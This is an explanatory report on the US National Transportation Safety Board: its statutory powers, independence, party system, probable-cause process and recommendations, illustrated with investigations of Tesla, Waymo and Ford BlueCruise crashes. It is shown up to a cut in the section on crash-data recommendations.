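# The NTSB's Legal Role, Party System and Lack of Enforcement Power

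## What the law lets the NTSB do, and how it chooses road crashes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It establishes what happened, states a probable cause, and recommends changes that might prevent a repeat, but nobody has to follow its recommendations. Its work covers aviation, railways, shipping, pipelines and roads. Since 2016, its road cases have included crashes in cars that were steering themselves.

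A separate agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation (USDOT), can compel changes to cars. So when a partly automated car crashes, the NTSB may explain the crash in great detail, but NHTSA decides whether anything has to change.

### Why the NTSB stands outside USDOT

The 1966 law that created USDOT also provided for the NTSB, which began work in 1967 and took over air accident investigation from the Civil Aeronautics Board, an older aviation regulator. The NTSB was at first attached to USDOT, which also houses the agencies that regulate aircraft, trains and cars, so it had to criticise its own department whenever a weak rule had helped to cause an accident. Congress removed it from the department in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, stating that no agency could do this kind of work properly unless it was wholly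 separate from the others.

Such criticism is common. A recent example comes from aviation, where the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), another part of USDOT. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB made 33 recommendations to the FAA. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that the Board rejected 11 of the FAA's responses as failing to address its concerns. The most important of these disputes may well be over ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. The FAA had not agreed to require it, and the Board could not compel the FAA to do so. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the equipment could have alerted the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision.

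Five members head the agency. The President nominates them and the Senate confirms them (NTSB, 2026). They serve five-year terms and vote on the probable cause of major accidents. A staff of roughly 400 does the investigating, a small workforce for an agency that had more than 1,000 open cases in March 2026 (Funk, 2026). Most of the NTSB's cases are in aviation.

### Powers to find out

The Board's powers are in chapter 11 of Title 49 of the US Code. Under section 1134, NTSB staff who show credentials and give written notice may enter property where an accident happened or wreckage lies, and do what the investigation requires. During reasonable hours, they may inspect records, processes, controls and facilities connected with the accident. They may also examine and test vehicles and components, and the Board decides how each test is run, who conducts it and who may watch. Section 1113 lets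 the Board hold hearings, take evidence under oath and issue subpoenas. If someone ignores a subpoena, the Board can ask a federal court to enforce it.

When the NTSB investigates a crash involving a modern car, its power to obtain records may matter more than its right to inspect the wreck. Much of the evidence about what the software detected, and when the driver last touched the wheel, is in data that only the manufacturer can readily decode. The NTSB usually obtains this data by admitting the manufacturer to the investigation as a party, but it can issue a subpoena if necessary.

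Section 1131 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code gives the NTSB's road investigations priority over those of any other federal agency. Other agencies may take part, but they may not help determine the probable cause. But if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, notifies the Board that an accident may have been an intentional criminal act, priority passes to the FBI, although the NTSB can continue its own work.

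The section that gives the NTSB priority also preserves other agencies' authority to investigate and to gather information directly from witnesses and companies. The NTSB and USDOT have disagreed over how to reconcile the two provisions. In 2014 the NTSB proposed that other federal agencies should contact its lead investigator before questioning witnesses or collecting evidence. USDOT accepted that the Board had priority but denied that it had "advance approval" over anyone else's inquiry, and warned that waiting for permission could delay urgent safety orders. The NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2017), the final version of those rules, moved back toward the statute's wording. In practice NHTSA and the NTSB can investigate the same car crash at the same time, for different purposes.

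The NTSB investigates accidents to find facts. Under its own rules, it does not try to determine anyone's rights or liabilities, so a statement of probable cause is not a verdict against a driver or manufacturer. It must publish a report on each accident it investigates under section 1131. Since 2024, if a report takes more than two years, the NTSB must also explain the delay to two congressional committees and then update them on its progress every 90 days.

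### What the NTSB lacks

The NTSB can use these powers only to investigate. It cannot write vehicle standards, order recalls or fine a company for rejecting its recommendations. NHTSA can write those standards and order recalls, and it can seek penalties when companies break vehicle safety law.

| | NTSB | NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Outside USDOT | Part of USDOT |
| Vehicle standards | May recommend them | Writes binding federal standards |
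| Recalls | May recommend them | May order one after finding a safety defect |
| Penalties | None for rejecting its advice | May seek civil penalties for breaches of vehicle safety law |
| Evidence | Entry, inspection, testing and subpoena in the accidents it investigates | Subpoenas and reporting orders that can cover a whole industry |
| Usual question | Why did this accident happen? | Does this model have a defect or break a rule? |

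NHTSA's strongest power, ordering recalls, works mostly as a threat. Manufacturers begin most recalls themselves, some of them after NHTSA has started asking questions. NHTSA also doesn't approve new cars before they go on sale, since US manufacturers certify their own compliance with the federal standards. A flaw in a driving system can therefore reach the road before any official has examined it, which makes investigation after a crash more important than it would be if cars needed prior approval.

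Because the NTSB cannot regulate, it also avoids some of a regulator's burdens. The American Trucking Associations, an industry group, urged it to attach a cost-benefit analysis to its recommendations. The group argued that regulators cannot adopt rules that fail such a test, so recommendations that cost too much go nowhere, and worthwhile ones get lost in a growing list of recommendations with no cost estimates. This is a fair point about why recommendations fail. The NTSB replied that its recommendations are often too broad for a cost estimate, that the analysis would delay urgent advice, and that the regulator would have to redo it anyway once it had a specific rule in mind. It added that it often asks for guidance or a study instead of a rule, and that companies sometimes adopt its advice as good practice without being required to. The NTSB can therefore recommend what it thinks safest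 without first showing that the benefits exceed the costs, but this gives recipients a ready reason to refuse.

### Which crashes the Board takes

The law largely settles what the NTSB must investigate for several kinds of transport. It must investigate civil aircraft accidents. On the railways, it must investigate accidents that kill someone or do substantial property damage, unless they happened at a level crossing or involved a trespasser. It must also investigate any passenger train accident, except level crossing and trespasser cases in which no passenger or crew member died or was seriously injured. But section 1131 covers a highway accident only if "the Board selects" it.

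The U.S. Code's *General authority* (2017) had the Board select highway accidents "in cooperation with a State". Section 1210 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 changed this to "concurrent with any State investigation" and required the Board and state agencies to give each other timely access to the information they need, including for a state's criminal and enforcement work. The old phrase could be read to make a state's cooperation a condition of the Board's involvement, while the new wording provides for two investigations at the same time. That suits crashes involving driving automation, where local police may be considering charges against a driver while federal investigators study the software.

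The same act narrowed the list of railway accidents that the Board must investigate. Previously any accident involving a passenger train qualified, even a level crossing or trespasser case in which nobody on board was seriously hurt. The Board now has more discretion over some rail cases, as it already had over road crashes.

The NTSB has said it looks for road crashes that could affect public confidence in road safety, attract wide public interest, or reveal a safety problem of national importance. These criteria are broad, and the Board has preferred to keep its terms loose. When the American Trucking Associations asked it to define a "catastrophic" accident outside aviation and rail, a term in the clause that lets the Board investigate other kinds of accidents, it declined, citing its discretion under the statute. In 2018, however, Congress ordered the agency to build a database of its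 past investigations, partly to help it choose cases and allocate limited resources.

The NTSB opens at most a few dozen highway cases a year, out of roughly six million crashes that US police report. Well over 35,000 people die in those crashes annually.

A sample like that cannot give a crash rate. Suppose the Board investigated six crashes involving one maker's cars and one involving another's. The difference could reflect how many of each were on the road, how far they drove with automation switched on, or which crashes made the news. Because the Board picks cases that are unusual or alarming, even a large collection of its reports would not represent ordinary driving. The reports also leave out trips on which the system worked or prevented a collision, so they cannot show whether automation makes driving safer overall.

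A single case can show that a particular failure is possible and how it happens. If a system keeps steering for a long stretch while the driver looks at a phone, one well-documented crash is enough to establish that its safeguards allow this, and every car of that model has the same design. Finding out how often the failure occurs requires the kind of broad reporting that NHTSA can demand from companies.

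### Two cases from 2026

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, partial driving automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road at all times. From Level 3 up, an automated driving system does the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. At Level 3, a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system can reach safety without anyone taking over, and at Level 5, it can drive anywhere a person could.

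Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system in the cars that Tesla sells to the public. In 2026 the NTSB began investigating a fatal crash in Texas in which a Tesla hit a house. By mid-July its investigators had confirmed that the driver overrode the system (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). NHTSA was also investigating the crash.

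The override is important because it shows that the driver's input prevailed, which counts against the simplest explanation, that the software drove into a house on its own. It doesn't explain why the driver acted, what the car was doing just before, or whether the design made a mistake more likely. This early factual finding also comes well before any vote on probable cause. For NHTSA, the crash also raises the question of whether other Teslas share a defect that would justify a recall.

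The Waymo investigation concerns a repeated behaviour rather than a single crash. The NTSB opened it in January 2026 after Waymo's robotaxis had passed school buses in Austin, Texas, that had stopped to pick up or drop off children, which is dangerous and illegal even if the car hits no one. The robotaxis operate at Level 4, so there was no driver to blame or interview. The NTSB had earlier proposed replacing "accident" in its rules with the broader word "event", but dropped the idea after nearly all commenters saw it as a possible attempt to widen the agency's authority.

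Waymo had already issued a recall in 2025, which for its robotaxis meant a software update rather than a garage visit. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether that recall had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). A recall query can lead to pressure for a second recall and, if the company resists, to an order. The NTSB can study the same behaviour, explain it and recommend a fix, but if Waymo refused, the Board could use only publicity and persuasion.

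### How independent is the Board?

The NTSB relies on persuasion, so it depends heavily on its reputation for impartiality. Its separation from USDOT in the 1970s helped protect that impartiality. So did the 1974 act, under which the President could remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", as Democracy Forward, a legal group, has pointed out. By law, no more than three of the five members may come from one party.

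Board members lost their job security in 2026. The loss began in May 2025, when the White House dismissed Alvin Brown, a Democrat and the Board's vice chair, as CBS News reported in *Trump White House fires Biden-appointed vice chair of NTSB*. Brown, represented by Democracy Forward, sued in June, arguing that the White House had shown none of the act's grounds for removal. He later added a claim of racial discrimination, which Funk (2025) described alongside a similar claim by a member of another transport board. In February 2026, with the case still open, the Senate voted 50–45 to confirm John DeLeeuw, an American Airlines executive, for the rest of Brown's term, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026). Brown then sued again to recover the seat.

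In March the White House also fired Todd Inman, a Republican member. Funk reported that the White House cited reports of drinking on the job, harassment of staff, misuse of government resources and missed meetings, and that Inman denied the allegations and called the firing "a political hit job". If true, the accusations would fit the old statutory grounds for removal quite well, though three months later the White House would no longer have needed such grounds to fire him.

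On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that President Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission over policy. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "the President may remove his subordinates at will". According to the ABC News report *Supreme Court upholds Trump firing of FTC commissioner* (2026), the decision struck down protections against such dismissals at more than two dozen agencies and effectively overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had supported those protections. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the President this power.

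It was still unclear whether the NTSB was that sort of agency, because it mostly investigates and advises, whereas the Federal Trade Commission enforces the law against companies. The district court in Washington held that NTSB members nonetheless wield executive power and that Congress therefore cannot shield them from removal. It dismissed both of Brown's suits. *Brown v. Trump*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case, gives the date as 31 October 2026. Under the ruling, the President can remove Board members at will, even though the Board lacks the power to make a carmaker change its software.

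The ruling leaves the Board outside USDOT, with its statutory powers intact, but members who find fault with the administration's regulators, or with a company the White House favours, now do so without legal protection against dismissal. The White House did not tie either dismissal to a particular investigation, and nothing on the public record shows that the removals altered a finding about a road crash. The risk is that members become more cautious, which would leave little trace in a report.

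A more immediate concern is the number of members. Vice Chairman Michael Graham announced that he would retire on 2 October 2026, which would leave three members unless another took office first. Three is the legal quorum, as Ryan (2026) noted in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, so a single dismissal or resignation after that would leave the Board unable to adopt a probable cause. Three is also the most seats that one party may hold, so a President could in principle run the Board with members of a single party and leave the other seats empty.

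## How manufacturers join an investigation, and how the Board decides the cause

The NTSB admits organisations to an investigation as "parties" so that they can supply facts and technical expertise. A carmaker admitted as a party may also share the blame for the crash, so the NTSB lets parties help gather evidence but keeps them out of the analysis and the Board's vote on the cause.

### What a party agrees to

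The NTSB may invite organisations to become parties to an investigation if their employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and they have technical knowledge it needs. The FAA is automatically a party to aviation investigations, and the Coast Guard to marine ones. No organisation, including NHTSA, is automatically a party to a road investigation. A company's representatives sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, and the guidance that comes with this form describes party status as a privilege that confers no rights.

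By signing the party agreement, representatives promise to follow the NTSB's directions and not to withhold relevant information. They also certify that they are not acting for claimants or insurers, or taking part to prepare for litigation. No one in a legal position may represent a party. The NTSB also generally excludes executives with no technical role and almost never accepts outside consultants, so in practice a carmaker sends its own engineers. Police and federal regulators can take part without signing.

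The engineers may not share what they learn with colleagues outside the investigation unless the lead investigator agrees. That limit normally ends when the fact-finding ends. The ban on public comment about the cause lasts until the Board adopts its final report, which can take two years, and until then only the NTSB may release findings. As an exception for safety, a company that needs to warn people who use its products can send the lead investigator a draft of the warning and ask permission to release it.

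Joining also carries a commercial risk. The regulation on parties, which FindLaw reproduces, allows the NTSB to show one party's confidential information to the others, although the agency must protect that information as far as it can. A company that breaks the rules can lose its party status.

### From facts to probable cause

Investigators work in groups, each led by an NTSB chairman and covering one aspect of the accident. Every member signs the group's field notes, and any member who disputes something adds the objection to the notes. The chairman then drafts a factual report and asks the group for comments, but does not need its agreement. These reports go into a public docket.

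NTSB staff then analyse the evidence without the parties. Parties may still submit their own proposed findings and recommendations, which also go into the docket, so anyone can compare a manufacturer's explanation with the one the Board adopts. Staff present a draft report at a public meeting in Washington, where neither parties nor victims' families may address the Board members. The members decide by majority vote and can file concurring or dissenting opinions, according to slides published by the National Academies.

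The investigation ends with a statement of probable cause, often followed by contributing factors, which helped to bring the crash about but which the Board does not treat as the main explanation. Courts will not review the statement, so a manufacturer or a bereaved family that thinks the Board got the cause wrong can't ask a judge to correct it. *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review* (Green and Pounian, 2016) describes the case that settled this, *Joshi v. National Transportation Safety Board*.

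### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways while a camera on the steering column checks that they are watching the road. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in this hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles, eight days apart, killing three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes.

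In San Antonio, Texas, on the night of 24 February, a Mach-E struck a Honda at about 75 mph. The Honda had stopped in the centre lane, and its driver died. In Philadelphia, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E hit a Hyundai at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The Hyundai's driver had stopped behind a disabled Toyota, apparently to help, and the drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota both died.

In both Ford crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control to ignore, above 65 mph, vehicles that its sensors have not detected moving, because the company worried about false alarms and sudden braking in traffic. Automatic emergency braking has no such cut-off, but it requires high confidence from the combined camera and radar data that an obstacle is real. In Philadelphia, the system detected a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds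 before impact, with a confidence score of 0, and braking requires a 5.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash 13 days after it happened, when staff who monitor an owners' forum saw a post by the driver. The NTSB heard six days later. The NTSB learned of the Philadelphia crash on 2 April, 30 days after it happened, when a state police officer asked an NTSB investigator whether the agency had any experience with BlueCruise. The NTSB then contacted Ford, which had not known about the crash. The car had placed an automatic emergency call and sent Ford some data, but the data did not show whether BlueCruise was on.

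Ford became a party to both investigations, alongside the San Antonio police in one and the Pennsylvania State Police in the other. The police could read the airbag modules, which recorded speed, braking and seat belt use for the last five seconds before each crash. Federal rules do not require a car to record whether its driving automation was on, and that information was in other modules that only Ford could decode. Ford needed a special tool from the monitoring system's supplier to read the driver monitoring module. The NTSB concluded that without Ford's help, neither its investigators nor the police could have established even that BlueCruise was engaged.

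The San Antonio data show that in the last five seconds before impact, the driver looked at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1 and the road for 0.2. He was following directions to a charging station. Ford's system defined distraction as looking away continuously for more than five seconds, and even a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. So it rated him attentive, although he had spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen. It had issued alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, after longer glances away.

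A second module in the same car, which should have recorded what BlueCruise detected, contained no data about the crash. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost electrical power, but police video showed its hazard lights flashing afterwards, so it still had some power. The NTSB never found out why the recording failed.

In the Philadelphia car, the monitoring system reported with high confidence that the driver had watched the road for the last five seconds. It also saved one picture of her, taken two seconds before impact, holding a dark object in her left hand near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators suspected the object was a phone, but they could not obtain hers, and the police could not download its contents.

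On 21 November 2024 they tested the idea in a parked Mach-E at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan. Ford made the monitoring system behave as though BlueCruise were on and connected a screen showing its output live. A volunteer sat in the same position as the Philadelphia driver in the picture, with a six-inch phone on top of the steering wheel. He looked in turn at the phone and at markers on and just below the windscreen, while investigators noted where the system registered his gaze.

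When he looked at the phone, held upright or sideways, the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. It could track his eyes, but the camera faced him from the steering column and could not detect an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The system detected when he looked at the dashboard just below the windscreen, except in one position, where a sideways phone made him move his head and the reading flickered between the two zones.

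The volunteer was three inches taller than the driver, so the match was not exact. The test showed that the driver could have used a phone in that position without getting an alert, but it could not establish what she was looking at. The Board worded its finding to match what the test had shown.

### What the Board decided about Ford

The members considered both crashes at a public meeting on 31 March 2026, just over two years after they happened. The NTSB (2026) announced that the drivers' overreliance on automation had contributed to both, but the formal statements are more specific.

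| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The driver failed to respond because of distraction, likely from the navigation system, which stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise and disengagement from driving | The driver failed to respond because of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, likely from a phone, which stemmed from overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it |
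| Contributing factors | The car's inability to detect and respond to the stationary Honda; the Honda's position, possibly due to its driver's impairment | Driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone; Ford's inadequate integration of its speed management with BlueCruise |

In both cases, the Board found that the cause was the driver's failure to respond. In the San Antonio statement, it also mentioned what the car could not do, but it named the Ford Motor Company and faulted a design decision only in the Philadelphia statement. Ford sold the cars with a function that could hold them near the posted speed limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise with that function off or set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The Board named Ford even though the company was a party to the investigation.

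Neither probable cause statement mentions driver monitoring, so anyone who reads only those statements will miss one of the report's most serious criticisms of Ford. This omission is more surprising, since the report criticises driver monitoring at length. In Philadelphia the Board could not prove that the driver had been looking at a phone. In San Antonio it had a record showing that the system judged a driver attentive while he looked mostly at a screen, but it still did not list this as a contributing factor.

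### Tesla's removal in 2018

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, while Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, was steering. The driver, Walter Huang, died. Tesla joined the investigation as a party and its representative signed the party agreement, but the company then published crash data on its own.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended this on Twitter on 2 April. He said he respected the NTSB but called it "an advisory body", and said Tesla would always release critical safety data immediately because waiting would be unsafe, according to Fortune's (2018) timeline of the dispute.

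Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, gave the agency's account in a letter to Musk dated 12 April (NTSB, 2018). He had called on 6 April to explain the rules and warn that the NTSB typically removes parties that break them. Musk replied that Tesla wanted to remain a party. Around 10 April, Tesla issued another statement, which faulted Huang. Sumwalt called again the next day to say that Tesla was no longer a party. His letter described the statement as incomplete, analytical and speculative about the cause.

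Tesla, however, announced late on 11 April that it had withdrawn from the agreement. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, reported this as an attempt to pre-empt removal. Tesla said it had been correcting misleading claims that Autopilot was unsafe. It accused the NTSB of caring more about "press headlines" than safety, and said it would complain to Congress.

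Tesla's complaint about fairness was reasonable, because a party has to keep quiet about the cause until the investigation ends, while journalists and opposing lawyers can say what they like about its product. Its safety argument is less convincing, because a statement blaming a dead driver is hard to describe as a safety warning. Sumwalt said that nothing in the agreement prevents a company from acting quickly against a danger to the public, and the guidance provides a way to issue warnings. AutoConnectedCar's *Tesla Banned from NTSB Investigation of TeslaX Fatal Crash Due to Violations* (2018) quoted the agency's example of an urgent recommendation, issued on 19 March 2018 after a New York helicopter crash, that led to immediate corrective action.

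It made little practical difference whether Tesla resigned or the NTSB expelled it. The company could lose access to some of the evidence until the NTSB published it, as The Express Tribune's *Tesla, NTSB clash over Autopilot investigation* (2018) explained. The NTSB still expected Tesla to answer its requests for data and could issue subpoenas if Tesla refused. Tesla also remained a party to two other NTSB investigations in California. Removal was unusual, but in 2014 the NTSB removed both the cargo airline UPS and its pilots' union from a crash investigation, according to an NTSB release reprinted by Torque News.

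The NTSB eventually put Autopilot's limitations in the probable cause itself, together with Huang's distraction. That is harsher than either statement about Ford, but the difference may reflect how the two systems failed rather than punishment for Tesla's defiance. Autopilot had steered the car toward the barrier, whereas BlueCruise failed to react to vehicles in its path.

### The conflict of interest

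Most criticism of the party system comes from aviation, where lawsuits can involve very large sums. After a TWA Boeing 747 exploded in 1996, Boeing told investigators that it had no studies for or against the theory that vapour in the centre fuel tank had ignited. It later emerged that Boeing had withheld a study of the same hazard in military 747s. Salon (1999) objected that the companies with most to lose from a finding were helping to reach it. Defenders replied that every party had a conflict of interest, presumably meaning that rivals would expose one another's evasions.

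Jim Hall, then chairman of the NTSB, commissioned the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to examine the problem. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the arrangement usually worked well, but that its inherent conflicts of interest could jeopardise an investigation's integrity, or appear to. The report recommended strengthening the party process. It also found the NTSB short of training, equipment and facilities, which would tend to make it more dependent on the parties.

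The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported concerns that companies were lobbying NTSB officials over the wording of findings, and noted a proposal to rely more on government laboratories and universities. Green and Pounian, who represent crash victims, object that likely defendants are allowed to join investigations and victims are not.

The NTSB defends the party system on grounds of expertise and workload. Its paper *The Party System* says the agency investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, and about 500 in other kinds of transport, with about 400 employees. That is about six cases a year per employee, counting staff who are not investigators.

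The Ford case supports the argument about expertise. A university laboratory could have analysed the gaze data, but it could not have decrypted the module without Ford and its supplier, and more staff would not have solved that problem. The evidence Ford decoded and the test it hosted were both damaging to Ford.

The critics still have a point. Investigators could check Ford's power-loss theory against police video, but they had no similar way to check much of what Ford told them about its software. If Ford had left something out, as Boeing did, they might never have known. The defence that parties check one another is also weaker for road crashes. An air crash investigation can include an airline, an aircraft maker, an engine maker and a pilots' union, each with reasons to doubt the others. In each Ford investigation, the only other party was a police force, which could read the airbag module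 but not the data on automation or driver monitoring.

Tesla's removal shows how little leverage the NTSB has over a party. A company that cares more about its public image than about early access to evidence can break the rules and accept removal. But the agency finished the Mountain View investigation without Tesla as a party, and downloaded data from the car, so it can manage with a manufacturer that only answers its requests. It probably loses the help of engineers who volunteer information nobody thought to request, though.

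### Why damages suits cannot use the Board's reports

Manufacturers that cooperate know that lawsuits may follow. Section 1154 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code therefore bars both sides in a damages suit over an accident from using any part of the Board's report on it, as evidence or otherwise. A family suing Ford could not show a jury the Board's statement that Ford had integrated its systems inadequately, nor could Ford point out that the Board had listed the driver's failure first.

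Defendants have been keen to enforce the bar on using NTSB reports as evidence. After the 1989 airliner crash at Sioux City, Iowa, plaintiffs wanted to show a jury the NTSB's report to support their claims, including those for punitive damages. General Electric and United Airlines asked the court to exclude the entire report, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois's *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991). In a later helicopter case, one side argued that it was relying only on the report's factual findings, but the judge struck out the report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report and Expert Opinion That Relied on It*.

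The facts have much less protection. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* applies the bar to the report that contains the Board's determinations and treats investigators' factual reports as a separate category. The party form also includes a warning to companies that information from an investigation may be used in litigation. A plaintiff's expert could study the San Antonio gaze data and reach the same conclusion as the Board, as long as the opinion did not rely on the Board's report.

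The bar therefore has a limited effect on candour. If an engineer hands over damaging data, a jury won't hear a federal agency's verdict on it, but may still see the data. The bar probably helps the NTSB more. If its reports could decide damages suits, every party would have a financial reason to dispute each sentence, and companies might want lawyers beside their engineers from the first day. The statute covers only civil actions for damages, so NHTSA can still use a Board report when it considers a recall.

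## How recommendations are issued, answered and closed

Once the Board has determined the cause of a crash, it can recommend changes to anyone able to make them, such as a government department, a state, a carmaker or a trade association. Most investigations produce no recommendations. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the agency adopted 1,436 investigation reports that year and issued 131 recommendations. It keeps a public record of what happens to each one, but it sometimes closes a recommendation that nobody has carried out.

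### From finding to letter

Recommendation H-26-3, from the Ford BlueCruise investigation, followed the usual process. The report found that inaction by USDOT and NHTSA on data recording was hindering crash investigations, so it recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to record such data. The members adopted the recommendation with the rest of the report on 31 March 2026. The "H" stands for highway, "26" for the year of adoption, and "3" for its place among that year's highway recommendations.

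Section 1117 of Title 49 requires the Board to publish some of its reasoning with each recommendation. It must summarise the evidence from the investigation and any outside studies it relied on, including the safety benefits and other effects those studies identified. It must also mention any companies it knows of that already do what it recommends. This falls well short of the cost-benefit analysis the trucking industry wanted, but it gives recipients specific claims to dispute.

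On 14 April Homendy signed letters to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison and Ford chief executive Jim Farley. The NTSB (2026) told all three that it "would appreciate a response within 90 days". It also warned Ford that it makes all correspondence of this kind public and treats a reply marked confidential as nonresponsive, so a carmaker can't negotiate privately through these letters.

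The NTSB can also issue recommendations before an investigation ends, and it marks some of them urgent. It issued urgent recommendations in March 2025, two months after the midair collision near Washington, and in its annual report it credits the Secretary with acting immediately.

### Who has to answer

The three letters were worded alike, but the recipients' legal positions differed. Under section 1135 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must respond formally in writing to each recommendation the NTSB sends the Secretary, within 90 days of receiving it. The Secretary must state whether he or she intends to adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and must give a proposed timetable for anything to be adopted and reasons for anything refused.

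Section 1135 places this duty only on the Secretary and doesn't mention NHTSA or the department's other agencies, which the department covers through its own procedures. In an order dated 28 July 2026, which replaced one from 1994, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) told the heads of its agencies to reply within 90 days, or 30 for urgent recommendations. Agencies must also meet NTSB representatives at least quarterly and alert the Secretary's policy office to serious disagreements, including impasses over regulatory costs. Because the order is internal, a later Secretary could rewrite it.

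The order also softens one of the three possible answers, replacing the statute's reference to refusing with an instruction to "identify barriers that prevent adopting the recommendation". This may only be tact, since the order cites section 1135 and includes a commitment to follow it. But an agency could now describe its difficulties without saying that it refuses, and a plain refusal is easier for Congress or the public to challenge.

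Section 1135 does not require companies, states or trade bodies to answer recommendations. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB asks them to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, and then to send updates at least once a year. They may propose a different solution, which the NTSB will accept if it achieves the same safety objective.

Even the Secretary, who must answer the Board's recommendations, does not have to adopt them. A refusal with reasons satisfies section 1135, as does a promise with a timetable, and the section sets no penalty for missing the dates. For recommendations about airline operations, the Secretary must send Congress an annual report that explains any missed deadline. The section has no equivalent for roads, and in 2024 Congress repealed a separate requirement for annual reports on regulatory status. An agency can also answer without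 satisfying the Board, as the FAA's replies about the Washington collision showed.

The duty to respond produces a public record, because the NTSB must post every recommendation it makes to the Secretary, along with the response, in a free online database. Its annual report to Congress also lists the recommendations to USDOT and the Coast Guard that it closed as unacceptable during the year. A department that decides not to act must therefore explain why in writing, which is probably the most that an agency without enforcement powers can expect.

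### What the labels mean

NTSB staff evaluate each reply, and the Board's members approve a status. The NTSB normally tells the recipient by letter, but the Board can also change a status in a later investigation report, as it did in the Ford case. The definitions below come from the NTSB's *Status Explanation* and *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions*.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open—Await Response | The NTSB has issued the recommendation and is waiting for a reply. |
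| Open—Response Received | The recipient has replied, but the members have not yet approved the staff's evaluation. |
| Open—Acceptable Response | The recipient plans to do something that would comply once finished. |
| Open—Acceptable Alternate Response | The recipient plans something different that would meet the same objective. |
| Open—Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees, offers an alternative that the Board rejects, or is moving too slowly. The Board wants it to think again. |
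| Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action | The recipient did more than the Board had in mind. |
| Closed—Acceptable Action | The recipient did what the Board recommended. |
| Closed—Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient met the objective in another way. |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action | The recipient disagrees and the Board sees no point in arguing further, or the recipient took too long. |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action/No Response Received | The recipient never replied. |
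| Closed—Reconsidered | The recipient convinced the Board that the recommendation was mistaken, was already complying, or was the wrong body to ask. |
| Closed—No Longer Applicable | Events have overtaken the recommendation, for example because the company has closed. |
| Closed—Superseded | A newer recommendation deals with the same problem better. The Board can add "Acceptable Action" or "Unacceptable Action" to record its view of the recipient's response up to that point. |

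In the simplest successful cases, a recommendation is closed because the recipient has carried it out. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. Part of its tail control mechanism, which was missing a small lock ring, had come apart in flight. The NTSB made three recommendations to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, which had no duty under section 1135 even to reply. The company changed its maintenance manual so that mechanics must fit a new ring whenever they repair or dismantle the mechanism. It also clarified the assembly instructions and warned operators about unapproved seals. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that the agency closed all three recommendations in April 2026.

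When a recommendation goes to several recipients, each gets its own status. The database also shows an overall status, which is the most common one among the recipients whose entries are still open. In an NTSB example with seven recipients, two have finished the work, so they are not counted. Of the other five, two have acceptable plans, one has an unacceptable response, one has not replied, and one has sent a reply that the Board has not yet judged. The overall status is "Open—Acceptable Response", even though only two of the five have that status. Once every entry has closed, the overall status is the most common one among all recipients.

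This method can hide an unacceptable rating. In H-17-42, the Board asked six carmakers for better ways to tell whether drivers were paying attention. By March 2026 it had rated five of the companies acceptable and one unacceptable, so the overall status would be acceptable. A reader would have to look up the individual companies to find the unacceptable rating.

### Nine years of requests for crash data

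The dispute that led to H-26-3 began in 2017, with the NTSB's report on the fatal crash of a partly automated Tesla in Williston, Florida. The Board made three linked recommendations:

- H-17-37 asked USDOT to define the data needed to understand what a car's automation was doing in a crash, including its control status and the frequency and duration of control actions.
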